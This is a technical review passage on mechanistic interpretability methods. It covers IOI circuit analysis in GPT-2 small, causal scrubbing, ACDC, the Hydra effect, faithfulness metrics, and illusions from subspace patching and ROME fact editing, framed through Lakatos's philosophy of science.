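Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. It was higher where more latents could be active at once. Both trends would be expected from Chanin and colleagues' findings on spelling, but these results came from a different method and a much wider range of subjects. They are the best evidence so far that the absorption explanation holds outside the case that prompted it. The evidence is indirect, because Tian and colleagues did not measure how many of the failures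 were due to absorption. Sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are intended to avoid the problems of large autoencoders.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines whether the number of latents that may be active at once itself affects how often a latent that is active on a text is inactive on a paraphrase. The experiments vary this number and the size of the autoencoder independently, in nine combinations. According to the paper, not every such case should be counted as an error, because some rare latents may track a particular word or construction and should be inactive when a paraphrase removes it.

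## 2022–2024: Circuit explanations that failed stricter tests

### Choosing the right name

A circuit explanation describes how a network's parts work together to produce a behaviour, whereas a neuron's label describes only one part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave one of the most detailed circuit explanations. In it, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

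They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does much the same, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. They sorted these into seven kinds:

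| Kind of head | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | Looks back from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | Produces a similar signal by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the end of the sentence and steers the name movers away from "John" |
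| Name mover | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" to the output if someone has disabled the name movers |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change affect the final scores only directly, not through other heads. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on. To check what the name movers did, they also fed names to them. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

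Under this explanation, the model rules out names that occur twice, so a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not raise this rate (0.4%). In Lakatos's terms, the explanation predicted a novel fact and the experiment confirmed it, although Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

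### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues cited the BERT illusion as a reason to set explicit criteria for their explanation. To run the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. They did not replace the outputs of the MLP layers.

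Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. C \ K is the circuit after one has also knocked out a set of heads K. The criteria are as follows:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same damage.
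- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit there is some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so every head makes a difference under some condition.

The circuit did well on faithfulness, achieving 87% of the model's logit difference (a gap of 0.46). For minimality, the researchers found a set K for each head such that removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value. That is a low bar, and they acknowledged that some heads contribute little.

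Completeness was harder to satisfy. The need for it became clear when knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, an explanation that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful. But knocking out that sub-circuit leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model performs as well as before.

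There are far too many sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several kinds and had no obvious meaning.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than their proposed circuit's. Random knockouts showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the one-head-at-a-time search found similarly large gaps in both. So faithfulness could not identify the better explanation, and both circuits failed the strictest test. They reported this failure in the same paper that proposed the circuit.

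### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation where much of the IOI work took place, proposed a more general test. The team objected that researchers were evaluating each explanation with methods chosen for the occasion. They wanted to derive the test from the explanation, by working out which activations one could swap without affecting the behaviour if the explanation were true, and then swapping all of them:

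1. Write the network as a graph of computations.
2. Write the explanation as a second, simpler graph, and state which part of the network corresponds to each of its nodes.
3. Pick an input and work backwards from the output.
4. Where a part of the network has a counterpart in the explanation, replace its activation with one from a random input that gives the counterpart the same value. Apply the same procedure to everything that feeds into that part.
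5. Where a part has no counterpart, take its activation from any random input.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

Suppose a hypothetical network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the results. A's check should give the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so one can swap A's activations between them. The third number should not matter, so one can replace it with any other. If these changes lower performance, the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

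Redwood Research resampled activations because a network may depend on a component's usual variation even if the component carries no information relevant to the task. Replacing the component's activations with zero or their average removes this variation, so performance can fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The team first tested its own earlier explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to this explanation, some heads check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one. Another head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The model kept 88% of its performance when the team tested a detailed account of the first check, 84% with a detailed account of the second, and 72% with both.

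They then tested a common account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads predict B after the next A. In the simple version of the account, the head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. When this version was tested on a two-layer model, only 35% of performance survived. The figure rose to 86% after the team allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens and added further paths for information. Part of this gain may not reflect a better explanation, since the test permits fewer swaps when an explanation treats more things as relevant, and an explanation that treated everything as relevant would score 100%. Still, the test exposed a gap in a well-known explanation and helped the team find some of what was missing.

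A false explanation can also pass the test when two properties always occur together in the data, because the test cannot show which one the network detects. An explanation can even score better by leaving something out. The team gave the negative name movers as an example, because someone who ignores them may overestimate how much of the behaviour the other heads explain. The simpler IOI circuit's good score is consistent with this warning.

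Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later commented on the Redwood Research post that its main contribution was negative results, including mediocre results for IOI, and that the team had given up interpretability within months. He doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys. Another commenter replied by pointing to explanations of toy models that had held up well under the same test, including one for modular arithmetic. Most researchers who met such failures changed their methods or their account of a particular circuit, but Shlegeris gave up what the first section proposed as the hard core, at least for realistic models.

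### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the most laborious step. A researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour and altered prompts that do not. Starting at the output, ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and replaces the value each carries with the value from the altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

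In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is an impressive reproduction, but judging ACDC against published circuits assumes that those circuits are right, and Wang and colleagues had already reported that theirs was incomplete. The results also depended heavily on the altered prompts, and Conmy and colleagues warned that ACDC was not robust. It did poorly on two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known exactly, unless the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from altered prompts.

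### Components that take over

A team at Google DeepMind noticed a problem with ablation while working on a similar automated search. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance by calculating how much its output directly raised the predicted token's score, and also by replacing that output with values from other prompts to see how far the score fell.

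For most layers and prompts, the second figure was smaller than the first. This was unexpected, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. So if a layer directly contributes 3 points, ablating it might lower the score by only 0.9, and a researcher who relied on ablation would badly underestimate the layer's normal contribution.

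The name "Hydra effect" describes only part of the compensation. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where 92% of the variance in how later layers changed could be explained. But nearly all of the response there came from MLPs suppressing the predicted token less, rather than from other attention layers compensating.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that their backup heads arose from dropout, a common training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. If so, backup behaviour should be weaker or absent in a model trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues studied such a model, and it still compensated. In Lakatos's terms, the dropout hypothesis made a new prediction that failed, as with Vulcan. The result shows that dropout is not necessary for the effect, but dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small.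 McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour backups.

Their finding also raises the question of what it means for a layer to be "responsible" for an answer. Removing the layer that produced the answer makes little difference if another layer then produces it instead. McGrath and colleagues thought that formal theories of actual causation might help. Research on self-repair has continued in papers such as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

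### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones.

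Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and scored how well the models predicted closing brackets. An attention head selects which positions to read from by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. The researchers simplified these vectors in the second layer. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

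A simplified model can also misrepresent the original by outperforming it. When the researchers made the head put all its attention on one position, the simplified model did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code, which they tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. After they simplified a single head, which appeared to be an induction head, the model's predictions matched the original's in 75% of such cases in Java, and in as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, possibly because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

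Friedman and colleagues suggested that simplification keeps the features that explain most of the variation in the data. In the bracket models, it preserved coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones that mattered only in harder cases. This explanation is more than a warning to test on new data because it draws on how networks represent features. It also fits their finding that the gaps were larger on tasks that require precise copying or matching, although they had not predicted this pattern before the experiment. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

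### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how faithfulness is measured. They identified six choices that researchers must make, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which values to substitute, and whether to treat each position in the text separately. In the seven earlier studies they compared, no two teams made all the same choices.

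Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation method used to test the IOI circuit, which they described as the most studied circuit in a language model. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, scores rose substantially. Scores were lower when they resampled activations instead of averaging them, or when they ablated every position in the text. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did.

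A circuit's score also depended on how it was averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the model's difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. A circuit may therefore score well on average while behaving quite differently from the model on many prompts.

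Miller and colleagues also replied to the charge that such scores are arbitrary, arguing that different ablations test different claims. Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name. Zero ablation therefore suits a researcher explaining how the model predicts that a name comes next, while averaging suits one explaining only how it chooses between names.

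This explained why ACDC had failed on the tiny transformers with known algorithms, though it could also be used to excuse any bad score. In one of the transformers, one connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary if its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but essential if the value is replaced with zero, because the position information is lost. Conmy and colleagues had searched by swapping inputs but scored the results against circuits that were correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

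But the reply does not account for every discrepancy. If an explanation specifies connections, one should test those connections, as Miller and colleagues agreed. The choice of ablation also does not explain why a circuit would match the model on average but differ from it on many individual prompts.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) derived statistical tests from three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on a random prompt as to underperform it. Removing the circuit should leave a model whose performance is statistically independent of the full model's. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than irrelevant connections, whose importance they estimated by adding random paths to the circuit and removing connections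 from those paths.

The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into tiny transformers and four that they had found in trained ones, including one that predicts variable names in code documentation.

| Circuit | Performs like the model | Leaves nothing relevant behind | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
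| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that every head in the circuit passed their minimality test, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not, and because the test only required a head to matter after they had knocked out some well-chosen set of others.

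The first test is extremely strict. It counts only how often the circuit or the model outscores the other, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. A pass can also be misleading, because it means only that there was too little evidence of a flaw. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss flaws.

Shi and colleagues therefore added easier comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so there was clearly something real in the published explanations. Puzzlingly, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they substituted values from altered prompts, but not when they substituted zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not, on its own, good evidence of the circuit's quality.

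The IOI task is still used as a test case, including in the dispute over subspace patching. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small solved it 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, perhaps because they used an easier standard, counting only whether the model preferred the correct name to the other one. The circuit is also now so well known that an AI system that rediscovers it may only be repeating the literature. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

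### Where the criteria came from

Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as a part of the model's graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Faithfulness and minimality follow almost directly from that definition, because a part that cannot produce the behaviour is not responsible for it, and a component that never makes a difference does not belong in the part. The researchers introduced completeness, by contrast, after the backup heads had surprised them. But they also identified the assumption that had failed, that removing an important component noticeably changes the output, and turned it into a condition, which is close to lemma-incorporation. The condition was strict enough to count against their own circuit.

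Causal scrubbing and Shi and colleagues' tests are less tied to particular failures, because both teams started from what an explanation or a circuit ought to be. Both then found faults in explanations that other researchers had accepted. Miller and colleagues started from inconsistent practice, but their idea that the ablation partly defines the task solved a puzzle that somebody else had reported. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, criticizes most studies because they "employ ad-hoc evaluations and do not share theoretical foundations". That fairly describes how researchers chose their tests, but the best of these tests were not ad hoc in Lakatos's first two senses, because they led to predictions of new failures or successes that experiments confirmed.

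The criteria are harder to defend against his third sense. The 2020 essay that proposed features and circuits defined the nodes of a circuit as features. Wang and colleagues used attention heads instead, and said that their definition was coarser. None of the criteria requires the parts of a circuit to be features, so someone who believed that networks have no understandable features could still apply them all. The criteria were also not derived from superposition, which did much to explain polysemantic neurons.

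A defender of the programme could argue that circuits made of heads fail because heads, like neurons, are the wrong unit. The argument would be progressive if circuits made of features did better on the same tests. Early results were not encouraging. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes circuits of features for sentences that are ambiguous until a later word. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the model, one circuit scored 3.48 and another 0.07. Adding more features moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly. Because the models and task were different, these figures do not settle whether features would explain IOI better than heads do.

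## 2023: How patching a subspace can create the effect it seems to find

### From whole components to directions

A whole attention head is a coarse unit for an explanation. The S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit carry information about both which name is repeated and whether it came first or second in the sentence, so patching such a head swaps both. If features are directions in activation space, researchers would rather patch only the direction that carries the feature and leave the rest of the activation alone. They can try each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, but a 768-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions. Researchers therefore began to train directions, using an algorithm to adjust each one until patching along it had the desired effect.

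*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced one such method, distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a hypothesis written as a small algorithm with named variables. To test whether a network implements the algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions (another name for activation patching). They patch activations from a "source" input into the network's run on a "base" input and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. If the hypothesis is right, the network and the algorithm should then give the same answer. The share of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

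Geiger and colleagues used a tiny network to show why single neurons can be the wrong place to look. The network reports whether two statements, p and q, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right in all four cases. Suppose someone thinks that h₁ stands for p. Take a base input where only q is true and a source input where both are. Copying h₁ from the source should make the answer "true", but h₁ becomes 0.60, the sum is only 1.54, and the network still answers "false". The hypothesis fails because the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If one rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back, the first coordinate is exactly p, and swapping that coordinate gives the right answer.

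In a larger network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Freeze the network, choose a place in it, and decide how many dimensions to give each variable.
2. Rotate the activation at that place.
3. Overwrite the chosen coordinates with their values from the source input, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

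*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that training also determines the number of dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy, although they measured this on the rotation's training data. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, where chance was about 50%.

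Two of their other results were warnings about the method. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found a subspace that also scored 100% and seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts that only recorded which words were present. The perfect score had not revealed that the network stored the words rather than the relation between them.

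Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise the accuracy, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search. They saw this experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The results with large hidden layers also showed that DAS can find a way to control a network that has learned nothing.

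### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda worked out how a patch along a single direction can succeed although the network does not use that direction. Let x_A and x_B be the activations of some component on inputs A and B, and let v be a direction of length one. To patch from A into B along v, one gives x_B the same component along v that x_A has, and changes nothing else:

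x_patched = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

This can change the output as intended only if the activations differ along v and moving the activation along v can affect the output. If the activations don't differ along v, the bracket is zero. A direction with both properties need not carry the feature, because v can get each property from a different source.

Suppose that d and m are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Direction d is disconnected, meaning that the activations differ along it but no later part of the network responds to it. Direction m is dormant. It could affect the output, but the activations hardly differ along it in ordinary use. Now take the direction halfway between them, v = (d + m)/√2. Since m · x_A ≈ m · x_B, only d contributes to the bracket, and the patched activation is

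x_patched ≈ x_B + ½ (d · x_A − d · x_B)(d + m)

The patch changes the output because it also moves the activation along m, by half the difference that existed along d. Patching along d alone would have had no effect on the output, and patching along m alone would have changed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues also proved that if m is perfectly dormant, the effect is largest when v contains equal shares of d and m. If v makes an angle α with d, the movement along m is proportional to cos α sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

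Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. It multiplies the input x by (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state (x, 0, x), then takes the dot product with (0, 2, 1) to get the output, 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third passes the input to the output. The table gives the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

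| What one patches | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the component along v is 5/√2 for one input and 1/√2 for the other. The difference, 4/√2, times v is (2, 2, 0), which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been patched, although that unit still has its old value. Patching this one direction in the plane spanned by the first two units has the full effect, even though patching both units together has none.

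The toy network alone cannot establish that the third unit really carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that we can describe the same network with rotated axes, one of which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation along this axis is x/√2, and the network multiplies it by √2 to get the output, so this direction appears to carry the signal. Of the other two axes, one is now disconnected and the other dormant, and the old third unit's direction is a mixture of both. Calling one description right and the other an illusion requires a reason to prefer certain units. For transformers, Makelov and colleagues based that reason on the architecture. A similar rotation there would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, and earlier research suggests that MLP layers and attention heads do different kinds of work.

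MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons, and the weights W_out map their activations to the 768 numbers the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on later layers or the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as setting aside a subspace, the "behavioral null-space", for activity that does not affect behaviour. But training selects a direction only for its effect on the output, so the learned direction can still lie partly in that space.

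### An unused layer in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the indirect object identification task. They wanted to find the signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, which the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send to the name movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task.

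The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with "John and Mary". Reversing the signal should make the model favour "John", the wrong name. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training.

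They measured success by the fractional logit difference decrease:

1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before the patch)

It is 0% if the patch changes nothing, above 100% if the patched model on average favours the wrong name, and negative if the patch strengthens the model's preference for the right one. They then split each direction into a disconnected part and the rest, and patched along each separately.

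| What they patched | Logit difference decrease | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
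| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction behaves as the derivation predicts. Patching along it removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of this effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output is removed. Replacing the whole MLP activation has no such effect. The direction's two parts, the one that cannot influence the output and the remainder, are close to the equal split that the theory predicts, with lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75 where the theory gives about 0.71 for each. In ordinary runs, the MLP's output depended only weakly on the order of the names, and this dependence became strong only after the patch.

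The learned residual-stream direction lost little of its effect without its disconnected part, and other evidence also supported it. Makelov and colleagues used the name movers' weights and activations to calculate the direction that most shifts these heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads were also the only components whose contribution along the learned direction depended on the order of the names.

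The table makes this comparison look cleaner than it is. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later head, so none is strictly disconnected. The researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it did not affect where the three main name movers attend, which may be why the "disconnected" part still had an effect of 13.9%. The MLP patch also changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues replied that several heads contribute to the answer in this circuit, so even a component that matters may not change the answer by itself. That is reasonable, but it means the illusory direction would have looked like one contributor among several rather than the whole mechanism.

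The real signal might still occupy many dimensions of the MLP, in which case a single direction would misrepresent it. To test this, the researchers trained 100-dimensional subspaces. The decrease in the MLP was 62%, but it fell to 17% when they patched the disconnected and connected parts as separate directions. In the residual stream, the decrease stayed at around 200%.

In their most telling experiment, they built an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's, and used DAS to find a direction in its activations. They left the real MLP in place and added only the change that patching this direction made to the random MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction in the real MLP had. Since the random MLP had learned nothing about names, a successful patch in this position cannot show that the real MLP has learned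 to represent their order.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues argued that one should expect illusory directions whenever an early component sends a feature to a later one through the residual stream, with an MLP between them that the task does not use. The argument assumes that the feature has its own direction u in the residual stream. It also requires the MLP to have a dormant direction and a disconnected one.

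The dormant direction is easy to find because, in practice, W_out can write to every direction in the residual stream. Some pattern of neuron activations would therefore make the MLP write along u, even if it never does so on this task. The disconnected direction exists because the MLP reads the residual stream, so its neurons receive the feature whether or not they use it. The MLP's nonlinear function could destroy this information, but in GPT-2 small much of it survived. The researchers shifted the residual stream by a thousandth of its length, one way or the other along a random direction. A simple classifier could tell which way from the MLP's neurons 83% of the time. They also found that the part of the activations that W_out discards largely preserved the geometry of the neurons' inputs in every layer but the first.

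The argument also implies that a search should succeed in layers where the signal is present. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in every layer for the naming task. The effect was strongest in layer 8 and high in the neighbouring layers, where the signal is present. This supports the argument, though only for one task in one small model.

The same results could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but cancel each other out, so that patching the whole layer does nothing while patching one of them has an effect. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, because if d is disconnected and m is dormant, then d + m and d − m are such a pair. Models do contain components that work against each other, such as the negative name movers. Makelov and colleagues admitted that they had no definition of the true explanation of a network, but they thought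 cancellation less likely. Random weights produce such pairs too, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task, since the known circuits use only a few components.

They recommended searching for directions at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream, and checking more than the final output. The residual stream is a bottleneck because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token position goes through it, so a signal cannot bypass a patch there. A signal can bypass an MLP, so a patch in the MLP can open a second route while the first keeps working.

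### Editing facts where they do not seem to be stored

The same mathematics helped to explain a puzzle about facts in language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model, such as making it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They chose where to intervene using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring certain layers brings the answer back, those layers presumably carry the fact. On average, the MLP layers with the largest effects were fairly early, so ROME edited one of those.

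In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had answered correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, even though tracing placed many of the facts outside the early and middle layers. The average was also above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

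Edits also did not work better where tracing found more of the fact. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Nearly all edits outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model, GPT2-XL. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

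This was an anomaly for a common way of checking explanations. Many researchers had located a behaviour in some part of a network, changed that part, and taken the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. Olah and colleagues had proposed testing accounts of circuits by editing weights. Hase and colleagues suggested that tracing still shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where one can best intervene. To explain why edits succeed elsewhere, they hypothesised that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They also saw a difficulty with this hypothesis, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and they left the matter to future research.

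Makelov and colleagues first tested patches on pairs of facts that GPT2-XL got right, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in a single MLP layer and patched along it from one subject to the other, which often made the model give the first subject's answer. As in the naming task, the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

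They then showed that a ROME edit closely resembles such a patch. ROME makes a rank-1 edit, which adds to W_out a table of numbers built from just two vectors, a and b. If x is the vector of the MLP's neuron activations, the edit changes the layer's output by

(b · x) a

The vector b determines when the edit acts, and a determines what it writes. ROME chooses b so that b · x is 1 when x is the typical activation for the Eiffel Tower, while keeping the overall change to the layer's output on other inputs as small as possible. It chooses a to push the model towards "Rome". A patch along v from another activation x′ changes the layer's output by

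(v · x′ − v · x) W_out v

This is also a number that depends on x, multiplied by a fixed vector. To imitate the edit, one needs a direction v for which W_out v points along a and v · x varies in step with b · x. Makelov and colleagues built it from two parts:

v = αp + u, where W_out p = a and W_out u = 0

The first part changes the output in the same way as the edit, and α sets its size. The second part has no effect on the output, so one can choose it to make v · x follow b · x as closely as possible. The illusion likewise combines a part that can affect the output with a disconnected part that responds to the input.

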